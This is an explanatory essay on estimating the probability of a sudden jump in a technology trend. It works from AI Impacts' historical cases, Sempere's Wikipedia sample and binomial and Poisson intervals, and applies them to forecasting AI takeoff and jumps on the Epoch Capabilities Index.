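# Estimating the probability of a jump in a new technology trend from a few historical cases

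## What the historical record contains

In technology forecasting, a discontinuity, or jump, is sudden progress on some measure, well ahead of what extrapolation would have suggested. Forecasters measure its size in years of progress at the previous rate, so a bridge that appears a century earlier than that rate would have produced it is a 100-year jump. Most new records are not jumps. The share of past technologies that jumped is a base rate, which a forecaster can use as a starting probability for a technology whose course is still unknown.

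People who forecast artificial intelligence need this probability because they disagree about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and much of the dispute is over how abrupt it will be. The research group AI Impacts studies the long-run course of AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* links a jump on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) to very sudden and surprising events, such as one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage over all others, or a single deployment that matters more than any other. Both arguably require a large jump, so the case for planning around them depends on how probable a jump is. AI Impacts turned to history partly because people disagreed so much. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* the group called the debate disappointing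 because hardly anyone had changed anyone else's mind.

### Finding and measuring the jumps

The historical counts come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020). The researchers first collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts, a bounty on the group's website and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. For each suggestion it examined, the team looked for a quantity with measurements over a long enough period. The team dropped many suggestions for lack of data and never finished with around fifty of them. The final set covers 21 areas of technology and 38 trends, where a trend is the record of one measure over time.

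One area can contain several trends. Structure height has four, because measures such as the tallest structure ever built, the tallest one standing at the time and the tallest building have different histories. The team left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

To size a jump, the researchers take the gain since the last record, convert it into years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtract the years that really passed. In their own example a technology stands at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, five years went by in the meantime, and the jump is therefore 95 years. For a trend that grows by a constant amount each year, with old record $x_0$, new record $x_1$, earlier rate $r$ and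 elapsed time $t$:

$$\text{jump} = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - t$$

For exponential growth the same reasoning applies to the logarithm of the measure.

Superconductors lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year, but between 1986 and 1987 it rose from about 35 to 93 kelvin. That 58-kelvin increase equals about 141 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the one year that passed gives a jump of 140 years. The subtraction matters more in stagnant fields. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once, the formula gives a jump of zero.

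Estimating the earlier rate requires the most judgement. The researchers assumed that a trend was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and they chose by eye how far back the relevant trend began. They used the average rate between the first and last points of that stretch rather than fitting a line through all the points. They expected faster progress to continue after two jumps in a row, but not after one, so a burst of rapid improvement may be recorded as one or two jumps followed by a new, steeper trend. They did not measure a jump where a record had fewer than two predecessors, or where they suspected earlier data were missing.

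AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of earlier progress and large if it equals at least 100 years. In a sparse or erratic record, almost any new point will land far from the trend line, so a researcher also judged, case by case, whether the jump clearly departed from a well-formed earlier trend. AI Impacts describes the jumps that did as robust.

The second test removes some very large jumps. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure, but it is not robust because that record had hardly moved for centuries. Columbus's second voyage made a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts attributes this to causes that have little to do with technology: crossing times varied, the crew had experience, and they were deliberately sailing there this time.

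### The ten large robust jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that passed both tests. An event here is the single development behind a jump. The sizes below come from the project's case studies.

| Event | Date | Measure | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 9,000 |
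| SS *Great Eastern*, a British steamship | 1858 | Ship size | 416 by tonnage, 407 by displacement |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
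| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers, and of military payloads, across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the Soviet R-7 | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
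| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The sizes differ so much partly because they are measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, and so reflect the slowness of the earlier trend as much as the height of the step. The Pyramid of Djoser stood 62.5 metres high, nearly five times the previous record of 13 metres, and the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the pyramid's jump at about 9,000 years, more than twenty times the ship's. Builders had needed thousands of years to get from 5 metres to 13, and at that pace a fivefold gain would have taken thousands more, whereas nineteenth-century ships were already growing quickly.

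The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researcher fits to the earlier data. For the *Great Eastern*, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* uses Royal Navy ships of the line as a stand-in for ships in general and assumes exponential growth. The naval data look more like a hyperbola, which steepens until it reaches infinity at a fixed date, in this case around 1869. Measured against the hyperbola, the jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13, because that curve implies arbitrarily large ships by around 1869. No such ships appeared, and some forty years passed before anyone launched a ship longer than the *Great Eastern*. That is some reason to keep it on the list, though it is the entry most sensitive to the choice of curve.

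The record of bridge spans follows neither a straight line nor an exponential curve, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* warns that the size of each jump depends on the trend line used to measure it. The George Washington Bridge, with a main span of 3,501 feet, remained a jump under every alternative line the researchers tried informally.

A technology can jump on one measure but not on another. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives went from about half the power of TNT by weight to about twice its power. An early nuclear bomb was around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that producing one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. These figures are rough, and the TNT price covers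 only the explosive material, but they show no jump, or even clear progress, in explosive power per dollar.

The telegraph cables are included because of a similar choice. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the time to send 140 characters, a length the researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary. The 1858 cable took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message and failed within weeks. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

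In a few cases the cause of the jump is fairly well understood, and an abrupt change in one trend may come from gradual change in another. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but this couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane had the range to cross it. By 1919 planes were several times faster than liners, so the first record-setting flight added years of gradual gains to the record at once. The ICBM followed the same pattern more strictly. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its path, so its range depends on its speed, and any missile able to cross an ocean has to be very fast. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* is unsure of the R-7's exact speed but concludes that the jump must have been at least 100 years, since a slower missile would have fallen into the sea. Grace adds that someone who had been watching rockets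 get faster could have predicted this jump.

Other jumps seem to owe more to demand than to invention. Grace suggests that the Paris Gun's altitude may have been feasible for some time before 1918, but that nobody had enough reason to pursue it until Germany wanted a weapon to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Grace's best explanation for the *Great Eastern*, which lost money for years, is that its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good.

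### The counts and the choice of trends

The ten events sit inside a much larger set of jumps, most of which failed one test or the other.

| Kind of jump | Jumps | Trends with at least one | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jumps of ten years or more | 88 | 20 | 63 |
| Large | 39 | 15 | 29 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 | 10 |

The last row has three different numbers because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the fourteen jumps, and the *Great Eastern* and the transatlantic flight account for two each. Grace prefers to count events when giving an absolute number, because a researcher can always define more trends that resemble one already on the list. Any probability a forecaster calculates from this table depends on which column they use as the numerator and what they choose as the denominator.

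Eighteen of the 38 trends had no jump of ten years or more. Several of these involve developments commonly considered breakthroughs. Penicillin produced no such jump in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling steeply. The energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of transatlantic cables both rose smoothly. The eighteen also include the two trends closest to AI. The rating of the best chess program had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, did not produce one in the contest's error rate either, although only two earlier years of results were available for comparison.

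The researchers warn against reading the counts as the frequency of jumps in technology generally. They looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and AI Impacts describes the resulting set as "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. They wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and in what circumstances they arise. AI Impacts offers the results as a "loose upper bound" on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. However, the team examined some trends over fairly short periods and would have missed any jumps outside them, which could make the counts too low.

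Errors in the data seem a smaller worry, although the data come largely from online sources, including Wikipedia, and the researchers did not check all of them closely. Grace would not be surprised if further work changed the list of ten by one or two entries, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

### Prior, base rate and posterior

Forecasters turn a count of past cases into a forecast by updating. They start with a prior, which is what they believe before seeing a given piece of evidence, and revise it into a posterior, which is what they believe afterwards. Either can be a single probability or a probability distribution over several possible rates.

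Suppose a forecaster thinks that the share of trends of some kind that contain a jump is either 10% or 50%, and considers the two equally likely. The probability that the next trend contains a jump is then 30%, the average of the two. The forecaster examines three trends and finds no jumps. The chance of this result is 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if the true rate is 10%, and 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) if it is 50%. To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the chance of the result under that rate, then rescales the two products so that they add up to one. The probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to 85%, and the probability of a jump in the next trend falls from 30% to about 16%.

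None of the three cases contains a jump, but three cases are too few to justify a forecast of zero. If a fourth trend contains a jump, belief in the lower rate drops back to 54% and the forecast rises to about 28%. That one observation reverses most of the effect of the other three, which is normal with so few cases.

The posterior from the historical cases serves as the forecaster's prior for a new technology, which is then updated on evidence specific to that technology. AI Impacts follows this order for AI. It first considers how likely a jump would seem to someone with no particular knowledge of AGI, then weighs arguments that AGI is unlike other technologies. When the group had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, it called the base rate "extremely low" and found none of the arguments for raising it convincing.

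After the larger investigation, Grace concluded in 2020 that jumps were more common than previously thought, "though still not that common". Early on, many suggested jumps had turned out to be gradual, and Grace had taken the difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that few existed. Later suggestions were better, and the team also found jumps where it had not been looking for them. Part of the increase came from the more systematic calculation, which also picked up many jumps that do not stand out on a graph. Grace was less sure how much those matter.

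## Stating the event and the unit of the probability

To use AI Impacts' counts as a prior, a forecaster has to decide which event the prior is for. "AI progress will be discontinuous" could mean that some measure of AI will jump at some point in its history, that it will jump next year, or that the step to human-level AI will be a jump. AI Impacts publishes figures relevant to all three readings. These figures describe the same 38 trends but range from 0.02% to 32% because they have different denominators.

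| Figure | What it measures | Same figure for trends with at least one large robust jump |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | Share of trends with at least one large robust jump | 100% by definition |
| 0.1% a year | Large robust jumps per year, averaged across trends | 0.2% |
| 0.02% a year | Jumps per year, with the years of all trends added together | Not published |
| 1.4% | Share of new data points that are large robust jumps | 4.9% |
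| 14% | Share of total progress that came in large robust jumps | 38% |

### Trends and years

The 32% is 12 trends out of 38, and it isn't tied to a period of time. The data cover 34 years of chess ratings and more than 11,000 years of structure heights, yet each trend counts once. The figure also depends on how broadly a forecaster defines a technology. The ten events fall in nine of the project's 21 areas, so counting areas instead of trends gives 43%.

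The average number of jumps per trend also differs from the probability that a trend has at least one. The 88 jumps of ten years or more average 2.3 per trend, but 18 of the 38 trends (47%) had none. If those jumps had fallen on trends at random, only about 10% of trends would have had none, so jumps of this broad kind are concentrated in certain trends. The 14 large robust jumps show no such concentration. They average 0.37 per trend, and at that rate random scatter would put at least one jump in 31% of trends and two or more in 5%, compared with actual shares of 32% and 5%. Some of that agreement must be luck, since a single event caused several of the jumps, but when jumps are rare, the average number per trend is close enough to the probability of at least one that confusing them causes little error.

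The two annual rates differ by a factor of five because AI Impacts averaged in two ways. If trend $i$ had $k_i$ jumps in $T_i$ years, and there are $n$ trends, the two calculations are:

$$\text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{k_i}{T_i} \qquad\qquad \text{ratio of totals} = \frac{\sum_i k_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

If one trend has a single jump in 10,000 years and another has a single jump in 200 years, their rates are 0.01% and 0.5% a year, and the average rate is about 0.26%. Pooling the two records instead gives two jumps in 10,200 years, or about 0.02% a year. The average rate is the chance of a jump in a year chosen by picking a trend at random and then a year within it. The pooled rate is the chance of a jump in a year picked at random from all the years of all the trends, most of which belong to the longest records.

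The 0.1% is a mean of ratios. It leaves out trends where the researchers had looked at only one development, and AI Impacts gives it to a single digit, so the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%. The 0.02% is a ratio of totals, and AI Impacts does not specify which class of jump it covers. The trends would add up to about 70,000 years if it covers the 14 large robust jumps, and 440,000 years if it covers all 88. The larger total is impossible because it averages more than 11,000 years per trend, and most of the trends span a few centuries at most. The 14 large robust jumps therefore fit best. In that case, the three height records in which the Pyramid of Djoser caused a jump would supply about half of the 70,000 years.

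If every trend had the same constant rate of jumps, the ratio of totals would be the better estimate, because one jump in a short record can change the mean of ratios a lot. But the rate has almost certainly not been constant. Nine of the ten events happened in 1858 or later. Grace notes that most of the smaller jumps also came after 1800, and that scarce early data might explain part of this. Thousands of years of slow building in the ancient world pull the 0.02% down, and they are not very informative about a present-day technology.

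Leaving out the years before 1800 gives a rough check. Eleven of the 14 large robust jumps came after that date. If all 38 trends covered the whole period from 1800 to 2020, they would total 8,360 trend-years, and the rate would be 0.13% a year. Many trends are shorter, so the true rate for this set since 1800 is higher. For a modern trend, 0.1% is therefore a much better starting figure than 0.02%, at least before any correction for how AI Impacts chose its trends. Grace sees no obvious increase in the rate since 1800, and seven of the nine events that caused robust jumps after 1900 had happened by 1960.

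### Data points and progress

The 1.4% is the chance that a new data point, usually a new record, is a large robust jump. Converting it into a chance per year requires knowing how often new records occur, and the result can be badly wrong. The research group Epoch AI lists 13 AI models that set successive records on its index of AI capabilities between September 2024 and June 2026. If each of the twelve records after the first had a 1.4% chance of being a large robust jump, the chance of at least one in those 21 months would have been about 16%. With a chance of 0.1% a year, it would have been less than 0.2%.

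The annual rate is much more believable than the rate per record. In the historical trends, decades often passed between records, which gave time for a new ship or bridge to exceed the old record by a wide margin. When records fall every few weeks or months, each one is usually a small step, so a rate per record taken from slow-moving trends greatly overstates the risk of a jump.

The 14% is the share of the trends' total progress that came in large robust jumps, not a probability per year. On a logarithmic scale, the share is 16%. Explosives show how much such a share can differ from an annual rate. Nuclear weapons were the only large jump in about a thousand years of progress, a rate of 0.1% a year. Yet that jump accounted for more than 99.9% of the total gain in power by weight up to 1945, or 85% on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster in 1900 should have expected the first explosive a hundred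 times as powerful as TNT to arrive in a jump, even though a jump in any given year was very unlikely.

Grace therefore reads the 14% as the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large robust jump. Of the five figures, this is the closest to the question in the takeoff dispute, because human-level AI is a level of ability, not a date. The match is imperfect because the figure treats human level as a random point in the whole range of progress, and because a few trends like explosives, in which one jump supplied nearly all the progress, raise the average.

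### Fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list

AI Impacts' choice of trends was skewed, and using the right denominator cannot correct for that. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by starting from a list that other people had compiled for other reasons. Sempere took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had included a jump. Nineteen had one, thirteen might have had one and eighteen probably did not. Sempere called twelve of the jumps "big", which gives a base rate for big jumps of 12 in 50, or 24%.

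The Wikipedia editors were presumably not thinking about jumps when they chose their entries, though they may have favoured famous inventions and the English-speaking world. Sempere could also include technologies that lack a long series of measurements. But the estimate rests on one person's impressions. "Big" has no threshold in years, and Sempere concedes that someone interested in jumps might see too many of them.

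To compare the result with AI Impacts' 32%, Sempere guessed that a closer investigation would find about a third of the twelve to be large and robust. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, which Sempere rounded up to 10%. Sempere was not sure that the robustness test should have this much influence, since it excludes jumps that probably happened but are poorly documented, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press arrived in Europe. The sample gives a probability between 8% and 24%, depending on how strict the forecaster is. It is also not fully independent of AI Impacts' set, because eight technologies appear in both.

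Sempere then tried to convert these lifetime figures into annual ones. The average time from the first mention of a technology to its first big jump was 1,055 years, which gives about 0.1% a year. But technologies such as printing and aviation have very long prehistories, and no technology in the sample had its first big jump between printing in 1450 and the petroleum industry in 1850. So Sempere dropped printing and counted from 1750 for each remaining technology, or from its own beginning if that came later. The eleven waits were 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years. Their mean is 88 years, which gives about 1.1% a year, and Sempere uses 1% as the annual chance for a technology that jumps at some point.

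This calculation is flawed because it includes only technologies that have already had a big jump and ignores the years that the others have gone without one. Statisticians call these unfinished waits censored, because we know only the minimum time they will last. Estimating the life expectancy of people born since 1990 from only those who have already died would be the same mistake. Because the calculation starts in 1750, its average cannot include any wait longer than about 270 years.

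If the rate is constant, the standard correction is to divide the number of jumps $d$ by all the years of waiting, whether or not a jump ended the wait:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{d}{\sum_{\text{jumped}} t_i + \sum_{\text{not jumped}} c_j}$$

Here $\hat{\lambda}$ is the estimated annual rate, $t_i$ is the wait before a jump, and $c_j$ is how long a technology without a jump has been observed. Sempere's list has 38 technologies without a big jump (by coincidence the same number as AI Impacts' trends). If these have been observed for 100 years on average, they add 3,800 years to the 969, and the rate falls from 1.1% to 0.23% a year. If they all go back to 1750, they add 10,260 years and the rate is 0.10%. The list includes things much older than 1750, such as a Persian calendar, so the true figure is probably in the lower part of that range.

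These corrected rates are for big jumps in any technology on the list. Sempere's discount of one third lowers them to between 0.03% and 0.08% a year for large robust jumps, which falls between AI Impacts' 0.02% and 0.1%. This agreement is fairly reassuring because the two samples came about so differently.

Sempere presented 1% as the annual rate only for technologies that eventually jump, and multiplied it by the 10% lifetime chance of a jump to get 0.1% a year overall. Censoring still distorts the 1% figure. Some technologies that have not jumped yet will do so later, after waits longer than any of the eleven, and including them would raise the average wait. We can't tell from these data how much it would rise, because we don't know which of the 38 will jump later.

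### From a lifetime to a window

Few decisions depend on whether a technology will ever jump. A company or a government usually wants to know about the next five or twenty years, and for that it needs both the chance that a jump comes at all and some idea of when. With lifetime probability $p$ and an annual chance $h$ for a technology that does jump, the probability of a jump within $T$ years is:

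$$P(\text{jump within } T \text{ years}) = p \times \left[1 - (1-h)^T\right]$$

For an ordinary technology, with $p$ at 8% and $h$ at 1%, the chance in the next ten years is about 0.8%. For AI, Sempere raised $p$, the chance of a large and robust jump, to 30% and $h$, the annual chance if there is one, to 2%. A 2% annual chance adds up to 18% over ten years, and 30% of that is 5.5%. The same assumptions give 10% over twenty years and 19% over fifty. A headline figure of 30% is therefore consistent with a ten-year forecast of 5.5%.

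If the annual figure is 1% instead of 2%, the ten-year probability drops from 5.5% to 2.9%. Sempere based the adjustments for AI on forecasting experience, without a formal derivation, and expected that more thought might change them substantially. Sempere also suggested that they might hold only while humans are doing the research.

The forecast should fall as years pass without a jump. Ten years without one would be certain if AI is never going to jump, and 82% likely if it eventually will. By Bayes' rule, after those ten years the probability that AI ever jumps falls from 30% to 26%, and the chance of a jump in the following decade is 4.7%.

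A window can also be a stretch of the progress curve instead of a stretch of the calendar. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who replied to Sempere's estimate, thought 24% was a reasonable probability that a field has a big jump somewhere in its history. But the takeoff dispute is about a jump around the point where AI first reaches roughly human-level intelligence. Shah pointed out that a 5% chance of a jump there is easily compatible with 24% overall, because it only requires that about a fifth of the fields that jump do so in the relevant part of the curve. Shah had further reasons for going well below 5%, but this argument would apply to a forecast about any particular milestone, in AI or elsewhere.

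Shah's proportion can be checked against AI Impacts' figures. In trends with a large robust jump, such jumps accounted for 38% of all progress on average. If that also holds for Sempere's big jumps, the chance that a given milestone falls inside one is 38% of 24%, or about 9%. Using Sempere's stricter 8% instead of 24% gives 3%. Shah's 5% lies between these estimates. The probability should be somewhat higher if it also covers jumps that end a little before human level or begin a little after it.

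### Jumps, faster growth and starts from zero

People use "discontinuity" loosely for at least three kinds of event: a jump ahead of the earlier trend, a lasting change in the growth rate, and the first appearance of an ability that nobody had before. A base rate for one is no guide to the others. A jump and a change in the growth rate can each happen without the other, and a new ability has no earlier trend to compare it with.

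Lasting changes in growth are common. Grace found a relatively sharp one in 15 of the 38 trends, and a large robust jump in 12. After the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, took the airspeed record in 1956, the record's average annual gain rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. The doubling time of book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the invention of the printing press. Progress in superconductors sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year with YBa2Cu3O7 in 1987. Eleven years at the faster rate would add as much progress beyond the old trend as the 140-year jump did.

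The two kinds of event often occur together. Of the 15 trends with a sharp change in growth, 14 had at least one that coincided with a jump of ten years or more. Of the 20 trends with a jump of that size, 14 had a change in growth alongside it, while at most one of the 18 trends without a jump had any sharp change. Grace concludes that, if the relationship is real, a jump is a warning of more fast progress to come. But she made the observation quickly and thought it needed checking before anyone relied on it.

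Part of the relationship may come from how AI Impacts measures jumps. Suppose a trend gaining one unit a year speeds up to 20 units a year, with no sudden step. If the next record comes two years later, it is 40 units higher. That is 40 years of progress at the old rate, so after subtracting the two years that passed, the formula records a 38-year jump. Sparse data can therefore make a change of pace alone look like a jump as well.

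Land speed records show that progress can speed up sharply without a jump. Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. But the records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history. The researchers found jumps, of 12 to 25 years, only when they split the history into several shorter lines. In a forecast of AI takeoff, someone who expects AI to speed up AI research is predicting a change in the growth rate, and a low probability of a jump doesn't count against that prediction.

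A technology that starts from zero raises a different problem, because the formula for the size of a jump divides by the earlier rate of progress, and powered flight had no earlier rate before the first flight. To decide whether such an event counts as a jump, we have to find an older trend that it joins. The Wright brothers' aeroplane made the first powered flight in 1903, with a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if the aeroplane could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend set by ships, too little for even a moderate jump.

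Four of Sempere's twelve big jumps looked to Shah like starts from zero, namely aviation, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and, probably, PCR (a method of copying DNA). If a forecaster's event requires an earlier trend, those four don't count and the 24% figure falls to 16%. Nuclear weapons could still count if the measure is explosive power per unit of weight, which did have an earlier trend. Shah also expected many starts from zero within AI, such as language models acquiring arithmetic quite abruptly, but considered them largely irrelevant to the takeoff dispute. A new skill can appear suddenly while overall ability follows a smooth trend.

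Another reader objected to Sempere's whole approach, arguing that almost any development looks continuous on some graph, given enough hindsight and enough variables. The reader thought it better to ask whether the effects were abrupt for the people who had to respond to them. Large ships, for example, improved gradually in Europe but arrived suddenly in Tokugawa Japan. The objection is a good reason to choose a measure that tracks the consequences a forecaster cares about. It doesn't make the counts useless, because someone could also define and count surprises to outsiders, though neither AI Impacts nor Sempere did so.

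### Measuring a step in AI

Any statement about a jump in AI needs a measure with a long enough record. Single benchmarks are poor measures because, as Epoch AI points out, models tend to reach the top of the scale within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale on which models from different years can be compared.

The index recently rose by an unusually large step. Anthropic announced its new models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two days later, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in its newsletter, five points above the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equal 0.36 years of progress, or a little over four months. The time since the previous record must be subtracted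 from this, so the jump was worth at most 0.36 years. Allowing for the rounding of the two scores, the limit might be 0.43.

The result was still strong by the standards of the index. Extending the trend that Epoch AI fitted to the records up to June 2026 gives about 168 points for the second week of November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. A score can surprise people who follow AI from month to month and still fall far short of a moderate jump.

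The index also contains an example of a change in growth rate with hardly any jump. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It scored 136.6, and the previous record, from June, was 130. Models without this kind of reasoning had been improving by 6 points a year, so the gain equaled 1.1 years of progress, or about 0.9 after subtracting the twelve weeks between the two releases. But the pace afterwards was 14 points a year, more than twice as fast. A forecaster who counted only jumps equal to ten years of progress would have recorded no event in 2024.

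On a trend this fast, the thresholds from the historical study are extremely high. A moderate jump would have to beat the previous record by at least 140 points. Scores rose about 48 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5.2, so a single release would have to add nearly three times as much. A large jump would need 1,400 points. It is very unclear whether such scores would mean anything, because nobody has calibrated the scale that high. A jump worth two years of progress might well upset the balance between rival companies, but the historical study did not count jumps of less than ten years, so it gives no base rate for them.

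The choice of measure can also change the size of a step, as it did with nuclear weapons. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. The largest earlier model, four months older, had 17 billion. The record had already grown from 1.5 to 17 billion in about a year, and at that rate the tenfold increase to GPT-3 was worth just under a year of progress. Subtracting the four months between the two models puts GPT-3 about seven months ahead of the trend. On the measure the developers were trying to improve, how accurately the model predicts text, GPT-3 seems to have been roughly on trend.

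A high score on an index of benchmarks does not guarantee usefulness at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's offices. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A measure of completed work might have a different trend and different jumps than the index.

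A forecaster must also decide whose models count. On 4 December, Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, cited a new Anthropic post in which an internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the index, while Fable 5.2, the best public model, scored 179.4. Anthropic's version uses a different scale from Epoch AI's, so neither score is comparable with Epoch AI's 174. Lifland noted that the gap was about the same as the gap between two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If a laboratory develops several models in private and releases only the last, public scores may jump even though internal scores rose steadily.

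### A template for the target

A forecast that someone can later check, and that has a matching historical count, needs four things settled in advance.

| Part | What to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The measure, who publishes it, and which models count | Highest score of any publicly released model on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Size | Years of earlier progress, and how to estimate the earlier rate | At least 10 years, at the average rate over the two years before the previous record |
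| Window | Calendar dates, or a stretch of the progress curve | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2036 |
| Robustness rule | What makes the earlier trend clear enough | At least ten earlier records, and a new score above the 99% prediction interval for its date |

The example is the probability that, between the start of 2027 and the end of 2036, at least one publicly released model will raise the index record by ten or more years of earlier progress, after subtracting the time since the previous record, and satisfy the robustness rule. The matching count in AI Impacts' data is the 16 of 38 trends with a robust jump of at least ten years. The 12 trends with a large robust jump would be the right count only if the forecaster raised the threshold to 100 years. Both counts cover each trend's whole recorded history, so the forecaster still has to convert the chosen count to a ten-year window.

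## Measuring the uncertainty that ten events leave

A few dozen trends give only an estimate of the probability of a jump. AI Impacts found a large robust jump in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%, but another 38 trends with the same underlying probability might well have included eight or sixteen with such a jump. A forecaster who uses 32% as a prior needs to know which underlying probabilities could plausibly have led to it.

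### Intervals for the share and the count

If each trend jumps independently and with the same probability $p$, the number of trends that jump follows a binomial distribution. The usual prior for $p$ is a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over the values between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and updating it takes only addition. After $x$ jumps in $n$ trends:

$$\text{Beta}(a,\ b) \;\rightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a+x,\ b+n-x)$$

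The prior therefore works like $a+b$ extra trends, of which $a$ jumped. The uniform prior, under which every value of $p$ is equally likely, has $a=b=1$ and counts as two extra trends. The Jeffreys prior has $a=b=\tfrac12$ and counts as one. It puts more weight than the uniform prior on values of $p$ near 0 and 1.

With 12 jumps in 38 trends, the uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 32.5% for the underlying share, and the middle 95% of the posterior runs from 19% to 48%. The Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 32.1% and an interval from 19% to 47%. The choice of prior hardly matters here, and the range of plausible shares is wide with either one.

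Most textbooks teach a simpler interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from 17% to 46%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this interval is unreliable. A 95% interval should contain the true share 95% of the time. When the true share is 50%, the textbook interval does so with 17 observations, but with 40 it contains the true share only 92% of the time. When the true share is 0.5%, going from 591 observations to 592 cuts that rate from 94.5% to 79.2%. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Jeffreys interval or one devised by the statistician Edwin Wilson. The two are almost the same for 12 of 38.

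The ten events need a different calculation, because a count of events has no fixed maximum. If events are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The exact 95% limits are the smallest expected number that would produce ten or more events 2.5% of the time, and the largest that would produce ten or fewer 2.5% of the time. For $k$ events, they come from the chi-squared distribution:

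$$\lambda_{\text{low}} = \tfrac12\,\chi^2_{0.025,\;2k} \qquad\qquad \lambda_{\text{high}} = \tfrac12\,\chi^2_{0.975,\;2k+2}$$

For ten events the limits are 4.8 and 18.4, so the uncertainty in any rate calculated from ten events runs at least from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. For the estimate of 0.1% a year, that range is roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. The real range is probably wider, because the 0.1% is an average of ratios, which gives extra weight to jumps in short records.

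### Trends that share an event

All of this assumes that the trends are independent, and they are not. The 14 large robust jumps come from ten events.

| Event | Trends with a large robust jump | Jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure ever; tallest freestanding structure ever; tallest freestanding structure at the time | 3 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Ship tonnage; ship displacement | 2 |
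| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers; speed of military payloads | 2 |
| First and second telegraph cables | Speed of a short message | 2 |
| R-7 missile | Speed of military payloads | 1 |
| Paris Gun, George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, YBa2Cu3O7 | One trend each | 4 |

The three height records had identical histories until long after the pyramid, so they are effectively one observation. Likewise, the fastest military payload crossed the Atlantic on the same ships and planes as the fastest passenger until 1957. Keeping only one of the three height records and one measure of ship size would have given a result of 9 of 35 trends, or 26%.

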